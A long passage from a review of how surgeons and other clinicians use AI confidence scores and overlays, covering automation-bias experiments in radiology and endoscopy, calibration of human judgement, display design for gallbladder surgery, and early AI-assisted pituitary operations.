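Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. Checking a stated 80% to within half a percentage point, the precision of a whole-number percentage, would take about 24,600 cases. Checking it to one decimal place would take about 2.5 million.

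Dividing the scale at the action thresholds makes more sense than rounding to the nearest ten. With the thresholds used earlier, the display could distinguish "below 2%", "2% to 17%" and "above 17%", with the appropriate response next to each. Rounding would bring the display closer to what a hospital can check, but it would remove distinctions that matter for rare hazards. Both 1% and 3% would become 0%, although only 3% is above the 2% threshold for a pause, and a displayed 0% would be falsely reassuring.

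Wording can also imply more than the model has assessed. Cosma and colleagues advise against "green-light language" that implies permission to divide tissue. "CVS criteria appear met" describes the view, whereas "safe to clip" also implies that no duct is hidden from view. A surgeon could also easily take a coloured zone, such as GoNoGoNet's "Go" zone, as permission to cut.

Cosma and colleagues recommend that displays distinguish structures the camera can see from regions the model has inferred. A solid line for the visible edge of a duct and a dashed line for its likely course would do this without adding another number to the display. Velicki and colleagues argue that a system should not produce a recommendation that looks authoritative when uncertainty is high.

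### Timing and control

An overlay that stays on throughout the operation shows changes immediately, but it also covers tissue when the surgeon does not need help. It may draw attention to the coloured structures and away from everything else. One remedy is to let the team choose what appears. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a system for stomach surgery that outlined organs and instruments in different colours and let users hide each type separately. In a system that also gives warnings, hiding an artery's outline should not turn off the warnings about that artery.

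A display can also stay off until the surgeon asks for it. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first live use of an AI system for pituitary surgery. The team left the main surgical screen unchanged and put the AI display on a second monitor. One foot pedal turned on the outlines of anatomical structures, and a second added a percentage beside the structure's name, such as "Sella: 92%". The team used the display mainly to orient themselves just before opening the bone and the membrane around the brain.

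This design addresses several of the objections in the survey. The surgeon's hands stay on the instruments, the number is next to the anatomy, and the outline appears only when someone wants it. Surgeons can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's, which may reduce anchoring. However, they still have to look at another monitor.

The system calculated the percentage 24 times a second and smoothed it to stop it from flickering, but smoothing also makes a display slower to show a drop in confidence. If a display averaged the scores from the last second and smoke suddenly cut the score from 92% to 40%, it would still show 66% half a second later.

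The main weakness of a display on request is that it helps only surgeons who know they need help. A surgeon who has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct may feel certain and see no reason to press a pedal. A hazard warning therefore has to appear automatically.

Cosma and colleagues suggest that a prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than a field that is always coloured. In gallbladder surgery, the obvious moment is just before the first clip, but the software has to recognise it early enough. A warning that appears only when the clip applier closes around the duct may be correct but too late, while one that appears whenever the instrument enters the view may interrupt the surgeon several times before the decision arises.

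These are recommendations, and none of the studies that Cosma and colleagues reviewed randomised patients or surgical teams to operate with or without AI and compared clinical outcomes. A reasonable design to test would combine an automatic prompt before the first clip with details on request. The prompt could display the unmet criterion with a request to check it, and the surgeon could press a pedal to see the map or the percentage. Cosma and colleagues would also let the surgeon dismiss the overlay, return to a clean view and record a disagreement with the system.

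## How other clinicians use confidence scores, and when they over-rely on AI

A surgeon can dismiss a wrong overlay only after noticing the error. Experiments on other clinicians, most of them reading medical images, show how often people miss an AI's mistakes, and some also test whether a confidence score helps.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard system that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category that they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

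| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. They all did far worse when it was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time.

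These figures do not measure how much harm a real system would do. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own.

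The AI's error rate makes a large difference to how often the radiologists are right. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted the same way, they would have been right about 77% of the time. But they might have reacted differently, because people who rarely see an AI make a mistake may check it less carefully.

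*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only nine readers, one or two of them could account for the difference between the groups.

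An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also spent less time looking at those cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. Adding a confidence score to each prompt could not have prevented the drop, because the AI gave no prompt for the cancers it missed. A surgical system that displays scores only with its warnings likewise gives the surgeon no score when it misses a problem.

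Teaching doctors about AI does not necessarily protect them from its mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model. Those who received suggestions with serious mistakes in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may lie in how doctors take advice in general.

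Clinicians who over-rely on an AI can still do better with it than without it if it is right often enough. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a Radiological Society of North America press release about the mammography experiment, lists possible safeguards, including displaying the probability of each output. Dratsch and colleagues did not test this, but *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) had already reported a test on 72 people recruited online.

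The participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. They did 20 practice cases with feedback and then 40 more. Each time, they gave their own answer before choosing between it and the AI's, and they earned a small bonus for being right. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated.

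When participants couldn't see the AI's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they could see the score, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. Designers would hope for this, but the participants' final answers were no more accurate than without the score.

A little arithmetic shows why. On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let h be the person's chance of being right on a certain kind of case, and a the AI's chance. Then

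a − h = P(only the AI is right) − P(only the person is right)

because the cases that both get right cancel out. In a disagreement, the AI is therefore the better choice whenever a is greater than h. A confidence score tells the person what a is. It can improve on a fixed habit of following the AI, or of ignoring it, only if a is above h in some cases and below it in others.

In the census experiment, people were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, averaging 65% accuracy compared with the AI's 75%. They would have done best by always accepting the AI's answer, so the score could not help them identify cases in which to trust themselves instead. Showing the score made people more likely to follow the AI when it was confident, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases anyway.

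How much a pair can gain also depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. The table is based on the accuracies from the experiment (75% and 65%) and the assumption that the person always chooses the right side when the two disagree.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong | 25% | 75% |
| The errors are independent | 9% | 91% |
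| They are never wrong on the same case | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, even someone who always knew when to trust the AI could do no better than the AI alone. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think overlapping errors explain their result, since the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. They had tried to reduce the overlap by withholding marital status from the AI in half of the groups and telling participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference. But the AI was 83% accurate without marital status and 84% accurate with it, so the extra information was of little use.

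### When uncertainty information helped

Other experiments with members of the public have found that showing an AI's uncertainty helps. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to make predictions about income, credit risk or students' grades. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy a good deal. Adding the uncertainty improved it a little more, but this second gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

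The uncertainty information was also unusually good. To produce it, the researchers ran 100 slightly altered copies of each case through the model and looked at how its probabilities varied. They compared the results with the known answers before showing them to anyone, and they warn that using this method without knowing the answers would be reckless. Developers of a surgical system can check its scores this way on past operations, but no one can do so for an operation in progress.

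In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to name the plant or animal in each of 32 photographs, choosing from six labels. Participants answered on their own, then again after seeing the AI's ranking of the labels. About half also saw a probability for each label. The AI's top choice was right 59% of the time. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% with the ranking alone and 57% with the ranking and probabilities.

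Most of this gain could have come from following the AI more often, because participants still did slightly worse than its top choice. The results for animals hint that participants also drew on their own knowledge. They rated their knowledge of animals at 3.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.0 for plants. When shown the probabilities, they correctly identified 63% of the animals, just above the AI's 62%, but only 53% of the plants, below its 58%. A difference of one percentage point over 13 animal photographs is too small to prove anything, but people should have the best chance of outperforming an AI on subjects they know well.

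People also rarely outperformed the AI in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. Only 7 of 148 did so with the uncertainty information, and 2 of 150 with the prediction alone. They had the same facts about each case as the AI, which left them little to add. Clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, such as the clinical history in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

### Scores shown to clinicians

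In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the AI's probabilities did not help radiologists on average, because the uncertain probabilities misled some of them. In a smaller experiment, researchers studied clinicians' reactions to high and low scores separately.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in five rounds of ten images. The clinicians worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's answer in the second. The later rounds added the AI's probabilities, then the suspected position of the tumour, and finally the areas where the AI was more or less sure of that position. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

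The researchers counted any probability below 90% as low confidence. Compared with showing no score, showing a low score reduced the clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, and they took longer over their diagnoses. High scores did not significantly change trust, agreement or diagnosis time.

The effect on accuracy is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. They show a statistically significant fall of 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the margin of error would have to be about 30 times larger for low scores than for high ones, yet the margins for trust, agreement and time are almost equal. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If so, the 8.7-point fall was the significant one, but it could belong to either the high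 or the low scores.

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the fall to clinicians relying too heavily on confident answers. But if the fall occurred where scores were low, the images may have been harder, since an AI tends to give difficult images lower scores. Everyone also completed the rounds in the same order and saw new images each time, so the study cannot separate an effect of the display from fatigue or a difficult set of images.

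### Endoscopists and an AI that hesitates

The most encouraging results come from endoscopists, whose work is more like keyhole surgery. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 504 short videos from real colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large bowel, to 21 endoscopists. They judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. They viewed all the videos twice, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

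The AI displayed no confidence score. Its label appeared on the video and could change from frame to frame or be replaced by a message saying there was no prediction. The doctors took a steady label as a sign of high confidence and a changing one as a sign of low confidence. The table shows how well this worked. Each reading is one doctor's view of one video.

| AI's confidence, as the doctor judged it | Readings | AI right | AI wrong (approximate number) | Doctor switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement |
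|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 216 | 66.7% | 72 | 27.8% |
| Low | 1,456 | 71.8% | 411 | 43.8% |
| High | 4,608 | 86.3% | 631 | 82.7% |
| Very high | 2,807 | 90.9% | 255 | 88.8% |

The contrast with the census experiment is striking. There, the AI was always the better bet. Here, its accuracy was below the doctors' own average of 76.8% when it seemed unsure and well above it when it seemed confident. So the doctors had something to gain from telling the two apart, and they did tell them apart. (Their own accuracy was probably below average on the videos that made the AI hesitate, so their advantage on those may have been small.)

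In the same table, about 65% of the AI's wrong answers came in readings where the doctor thought its confidence was high or very high, because those readings were much more common. A doctor who double-checked the AI only when it seemed unsure would have missed most of its mistakes.

Wrong advice still did harm. On videos the AI got wrong, its advice multiplied the doctors' odds of being right by 0.54, which would lower an accuracy of 50% to 35%. On videos it got right, its advice multiplied the odds by 3.48, which would raise an accuracy of 75% to 91%. The doctors gained overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

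Less experienced doctors gained more than experts, who had less room to improve. Experts were also more vulnerable to wrong advice, which Reverberi and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that experts may prefer to accept a false report of an adenoma rather than risk leaving a real one in place. If so, part of what looks like over-reliance is a sensible response to the greater harm of missing an adenoma, just as it can be sensible for a surgeon to pause at a warning that is probably false.

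Doctors using the AI were 80.2% accurate. The AI alone was 84.9% accurate if the videos for which it gave no clear answer are excluded, but 72.9% accurate if they count as mistakes, so whether the doctors did better than the AI depends on how those videos are counted. Familiarity may also explain some of the doctors' improvement, because they all saw the videos without the AI first. They also watched the clips at their own pace, not while performing a procedure.

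### Advice that is easy to check

Clinicians may also use an AI better when they can check its answer quickly. Sánchez contrasts AI that marks a suspicious spot on an image with AI that offers a complete diagnosis. A doctor can look at the spot and decide whether the mark is justified, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one.

The trials in the review fit this pattern. In a trial with 685 patients, a program that marked possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a trial with 50 physicians who worked through written cases, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly change their scores (76% with it, 74% without). The model alone scored 92%. No one has directly tested whether ease of checking explains the difference between the trials, and the tasks differed in many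 other ways.

If Sánchez is right, that is another reason for a surgical warning to state which criterion is unmet. The surgeon may be able to check at a glance whether the cystic plate is exposed, but "Hazard: 60%" doesn't indicate what to check.

### Knowing when one's own judgement is weak

The rule for disagreements compares two probabilities, and an AI's score supplies only one of them. The clinician has to estimate the other.

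Suppose a doctor is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of difficult ones, and half of the cases are difficult. The doctor alone is right 77.5% of the time. An AI is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case and always gives a confidence score of 80%, so its score is perfectly calibrated. A doctor who recognises the difficult cases and follows the AI only in those will be right 87.5% of the time. A doctor who feels equally sure of every case doesn't know when they are more likely to be wrong than the AI, and will be right only 80% of the time by always following it, a gain of 2.5 percentage points.

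The endoscopists had some insight into their own accuracy. Without the AI, they were right in 64% of diagnoses made with very low confidence and 85% of those made with very high confidence. But they made less use of their own confidence than of the AI's. After a disagreement, they switched to the AI's answer in 70% of cases where they had felt very unsure and in 60% where they had felt very sure. The experts were more accurate than the others but less confident on average, so confidence was also a poor guide to which endoscopists were more accurate.

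Other clinicians may be worse at judging their own accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, cite a study that found no consistent link between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. They argue that this is one reason displaying an AI's confidence often fails to help, because overconfident people reject good advice and underconfident people accept bad advice, whatever the score.

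Ma and colleagues therefore tried to improve the calibration of people's own stated confidence, which they measured by expected calibration error (ECE). They compared three methods: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to treat each answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. The first and third improved calibration, but people found it tiring to argue against themselves and liked that method less.

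In a further experiment with an AI adviser, people with better-calibrated confidence made better decisions and rejected good advice less often, but they accepted bad advice no less often. This may be because most people start out overconfident, and making them less sure of themselves opens them to all advice, good or bad. If a surgeon is too sure that the CVS is complete, this openness would help when a warning is right, but it would not help the surgeon recognise a false confirmation.

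A surgeon could receive similar feedback from recorded operations. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon would estimate the probability that all three CVS criteria are met, and experts would later judge the video. If the surgeon said "90%" in each of 50 operations and the experts found all three criteria met in only 20, the surgeon would have good reason to take the next warning seriously. The feedback would have to come from the experts' judgments because most operations with an incomplete CVS end without an injury, which can make the surgeon's estimate seem correct.

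### Deciding before seeing the AI

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. The breast-screening readers spent less time looking at cancers that the AI had missed, so the AI's failure to flag them seems to have affected how the readers searched as well as what they concluded. If they had finished their own search first, the AI could not have shortened it. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view, treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and look into any disagreement, but says this proposal still needs testing.

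If doctors decide before seeing the AI's output, the two opinions could also be more useful together. A doctor whose attention has already been directed by the AI will tend to miss what it missed. Deciding first preserves more of the doctor's separate knowledge, although both may still make the same error when the image is ambiguous.

There is little direct evidence. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. The census and photograph experiments both made people answer before seeing the AI's answer, but neither had a comparison group that saw it straight away, so they cannot show whether the order mattered. Participants in both often switched to the AI's answer, so committing to an answer first does not stop people from changing it.

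People can also stick to their first answer. In the photograph experiment, participants' confidence before seeing the AI's labels was strongly correlated with their confidence afterward (0.72), which Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues interpret as anchoring on the initial response. In the GPT-4 trial, the researchers suspected that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them more resistant to good advice.

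Participants spent an average of 16 seconds on each photograph before they saw the AI's labels and another 10 seconds afterwards. This delay would hardly matter before the first clip.

A surgeon cannot judge independently where the cystic duct lies if a coloured outline has covered it from the start. A prompt before the first clip could let the surgeon decide first, by asking which of the three criteria are met before showing the program's verdict. But a surgeon misled by a visual illusion would probably say that all three are met, and might find it harder to accept a warning after saying so in front of the team. A trial would have to compare asking the surgeon first with showing the verdict first to see which effect is stronger.

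Regular practice at deciding alone may also help clinicians keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and no other study in the review measured such a loss of skill. If the loss is real, clinicians who rely on an AI gradually become less able to notice when it is wrong.

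## What surgeons have done when AI showed its confidence

Most of the clinicians in those experiments looked at still images or recordings and could take their time. Fewer studies have involved surgeons. The most direct ones concern removing pituitary tumours through the nose, an operation in which the surgeon opens the bony sella, close to the carotid arteries and the optic nerves. A misplaced outline could lead the surgeon towards an artery, so surgeons need to tell good outlines from bad ones.

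### Trust in good and bad outlines

A preprint, *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, tested whether the design of the display can help clinicians judge how far to trust the AI. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to one of two versions of an AI system that outlines the sella on video, and 64 finished the online exercise. The basic version (31 finishers) showed only the outline. The enhanced version (33 finishers) added labels showing how reliable the outline was, an explanation of the model, and earlier publications about it.

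Each participant marked the sella on six clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each attempt. The AI's outlines got worse with each clip except the last.

| Clip | Median trust, basic display | Median trust, enhanced display | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.521 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.035 |
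| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.019 |

Trust fell by 1.33 points with the basic display and by 2.00 with the enhanced one. Participants could therefore see much of the decline for themselves, and the extra information accounted for about a third of the 2.00-point drop. The evidence for even this effect is modest, because neither difference has a p-value below 0.017, the threshold under a strict correction for three comparisons.

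Trust recovered by about two-thirds of a point in both groups between the worst clip and the last one, so the gap between the groups stayed the same. If the last outline was good, the enhanced display had left people warier than they needed to be. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment, people who learned that an AI's confidence scores were poorly calibrated trusted its predictions less.

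The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels score 0.90. Participants' outlines were closer to the correct one when they had the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip.

The groups did differ in how much their scores varied when the AI was inaccurate. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.07 with the enhanced display and 0.21 with the basic one (p = 0.004). Suppose the median was 0.80 in both groups, with scores spread evenly around it. A quarter of participants would then score below 0.695 with the basic display and below 0.765 with the enhanced one. On these invented figures, the enhanced display would have prevented some of the worst outlines, but also some of the best.

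The confidence labels came with the explanation and the publications, so it is hard to say what produced the effects. The equal trust on the best clip suggests the labels were responsible, since a general explanation of the model's weaknesses might lower trust on every clip. But people may remember such an explanation only once they see the AI make a mistake.

The AI was also much easier to disregard in this task than it would be in an operation, because participants who distrusted an outline could draw their own. They received no hazard warnings and did not have to decide whether to stop drilling.

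### Outlines and percentages in a simulator

In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, surgeons operated on a realistic model instead of a patient. In the first phase, they tried the AI system and said their thoughts aloud. The developers then refined the system's outlines, which the surgeon controls with a pedal, and added a display of the AI's confidence.

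In the second phase, 19 neurosurgeons each removed simulated tumours with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. On a standard rating scale for surgical technique, they averaged 19.79 points with the AI and 17.32 without it (p = 0.027), a gain of a little over half the standard deviation between surgeons.

The trial cannot show whether the confidence display contributed to this gain, because it compared the whole package with no AI. The outlines alone might have produced the improvement, and the percentages might have had no effect or even reduced it. Testing this would have required a third condition with the same outlines but no percentages.

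A third condition would also help to explain why surgeons rated their workload 19% higher with the AI than without it (26.42 versus 22.26, p = 0.014). They may have found it tiring to read the percentages, work the pedal, or compare the outlines with what they could see. They still rated the system easy to use, and all of them considered it a useful training tool.

### The first patients

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour with help from AI that analysed the live video. University College London Hospitals called it the first successful operation of its kind, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*. The patient had been at risk of going blind, and Euronews' *World first AI guides live brain surgery in the UK* (2026) quotes him saying he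 could see everything in the room clearly when he woke. Relieving pressure on the optic nerves can improve vision without AI, so his recovery doesn't show that the AI helped.

Accounts of the clinical study differ on how many operations the system has assisted. The research team's preprint, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports on six patients. The system worked for four of them, and for the other two a recurring fault made it reboot and fail before surgery began. A September 2026 Pituitary Foundation article, which the neurosurgeon Hani Marcus co-wrote, refers to "the first six operations in which the system was successfully used".

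Both counts could be right if the team carried on after the preprint, which would mean six successes in at least eight attempts. The article, which is written for patients, may instead have described all six enrolled patients as successes. Four out of six is the more cautious figure, and it includes the failures.

Both accounts report no complications related to the AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon, but neither covers enough operations to establish safety. Even if the true complication rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six operations. For four operations, the equivalent rate is 53%. Marcus and his co-author say that the study was not designed to show fewer complications. Hormone results and time in hospital were broadly similar to those of earlier patients who had conventional surgery.

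The accounts also describe different users. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), trainee surgeons and nurses would see the AI's output on tablets, but the lead surgeon would not. The preprint describes a teaching aid on a second monitor. In the September article, the surgeon controls the display with a foot pedal and can see the model's confidence. The team improved the system between operations, for example by adding outlines of the carotid arteries, so its role may have changed too.

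A surgeon in this study could see a confidence score while operating on a patient, but it is unclear whether the score influenced any decision. The registry's planned measures include distraction, delays in the display, the accuracy and stability of the outlines, and educational value, but not how often the surgeon followed, checked or overrode what the system showed. The next stage will add 20 to 30 patients, again without a comparison group.

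Experience with a different overlay in stomach surgery suggests that AI may have little influence on surgeons' decisions. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* reports its use in 15 consecutive patients. The surgeons relied on their own view of the anatomy and used the AI as extra confirmation, so its occasional mistakes did not affect their decisions. Using AI this way protects surgeons well from its errors but also makes it less likely to correct theirs. The surgeons rated their workload at only 27 out of 100, but there was no measurement without the AI for comparison.

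### What an outline can do without a score

Larger experiments have tested coloured overlays that don't show the AI's confidence. Their results are the baseline a confidence score has to improve on.

Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, used recordings of three operations in which the surgeon had damaged an organ. In one, the team did not notice an injury to a ureter, the tube from a kidney to the bladder, until two days later. The researchers randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch these videos and two similar ones without injuries, either with or without an AI overlay. Participants clicked when they thought something had gone wrong, then chose the type of injury.

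| Video | Correct with overlay | Correct without overlay | Correct during the injury itself, with overlay | Correct during the injury itself, without overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% | 4.0% |
| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The overlay clearly helped surgeons notice the two ureteral injuries, and it did not significantly change how often they reported an injury in videos without one. But about half or more of the surgeons with the overlay missed each injury, even though they knew some videos contained a complication. The overlay highlights the ureter but does not show whether an instrument has damaged it.

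Each click paused the video, so this experiment comes closest of these to a decision to stop. But pausing a recording has no downside and doesn't keep a patient under anaesthetic. The authors' listed affiliations include Anaut, the company that makes the overlay.

In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to draw where they would cut the membrane near the pancreas. With an AI overlay, the odds that experts would judge a line unsafe fell by three-quarters. For example, if 40% of the lines had been judged unsafe without the overlay, about 14% would have been judged unsafe with it. However, the surgeons always drew a line for each case without the AI first and then drew another with it, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

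In a separate test, the surgeons found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the overlay, even though the AI's outline of the artery was poor. The area it shared with an expert's outline was only 28% of the area the two covered together. Knowing roughly where to look was evidently enough. A score for the accuracy of the outline would have been low, and surgeons who saw it might have ignored a useful hint. A score for whether the artery was in that area could have been much higher, and would have been closer to what they needed to know.

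### Changing the estimate without changing the decision

Surgeons have long had calculators that predict the risk of complications before an operation. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks and colleagues gave a national sample of surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. They asked the surgeons to estimate risk and benefit and to say how likely they were to recommend an operation. The study tested whether data from a calculator changed the estimates and, through them, the decisions.

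*Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a conference abstract, describes a randomised experiment in which figures and charts brought surgeons' risk estimates closer together but did not change their recommendations for surgery. The abstract's explanation is that surgeons act more on the gist of a risk, the general meaning they take from it, than on the exact number. A surgeon who revises a risk from 20% to 12% may still think of the operation as "risky but worth it".

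*Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016) found that differences in how surgeons perceived risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. This is an association, so it does not necessarily conflict with the result above. A surgeon who already favours an operation may, for that reason, rate the danger of not operating as high, and correcting that estimate would then not change the preference.

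Surgeons may be right to stick with a decision when the number changes, because the old and new numbers may both justify the same action. To show that surgeons are ignoring a number, an experiment has to move it across the threshold where the right action changes and see whether they act differently. These studies also concerned decisions made before an operation, when surgeons have time to think about a percentage.

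### Decisions against the clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied decisions made with very little time. Of the 35 participants, 20 were from surgery, mostly residents, and the rest worked in emergency medicine or critical care. Each listened to spoken reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds after it ended.

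Participants had no AI for some cases. For others, a display summarised the findings as the report went on. For the rest, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The display with predictions and recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.80 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference, and the display that added predictions and recommendations to it did not differ significantly from the summary alone. Participants took no longer to decide with either display than without AI.

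The timing of the answers casts doubt on how much the advice itself helped. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which participants were due to receive a recommendation, they answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, participants corrected the answer in only 15 of 66 cases. When a wrong recommendation appeared after a right answer, they abandoned the right answer in two of 31 cases.

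Final answers that participants chose before the recommendation appeared were also more accurate (64%) than those they chose during the report with the summary alone (55%), although the two displays were identical up to that point. This is partly because wrong answers that participants later corrected no longer count as early ones. But participants made too few corrections to explain the whole gap, so chance or differences between the cases probably contributed.

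The risk predictions and recommendations always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects either. In interviews the researchers used to design the displays, some emergency physicians found a risk level hard to interpret without advice. One physician said that seeing "medium risk" would have made them wonder, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

The experiment suggests that it is harder to change a surgeon's decision with a confidence score than to inform the decision before it is made. But a score shown earlier would rest on less information, so it should be less extreme. Mastrianni and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and time.

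### Trainees and experts

Surgeons expect AI help during operations to benefit trainees more than consultants. In Badaloni and colleagues' survey, 90.6% thought it would benefit trainees and fellows, and 69.8% thought it would benefit consultants. An earlier study of pituitary images, which The Next Web describes, fits this view. With AI, the average overlap between participants' outlines and the correct one rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Among medical students, it rose from 66.2% to 78.9%. The model alone scored 79.1% on a separate set of images, so the students may have improved largely by copying it.

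The results for practising surgeons are less clear. The simulator trial reports that trainees improved while the experts' performance "remained high and stable". But the four experts' averages, calculated from the published figures for the whole group and for the 15 trainees, improved almost as much as the trainees' did. The same calculation is possible for the pancreatic injury video in Ryu and colleagues' study, which classes surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery as less experienced.

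| Measure | Less experienced: without AI | Less experienced: with AI | More experienced: without AI | More experienced: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score in the simulator | 16.6 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| Pancreatic injury recognised | 63.3% | 81.3% | 84.6% | 70.4% |

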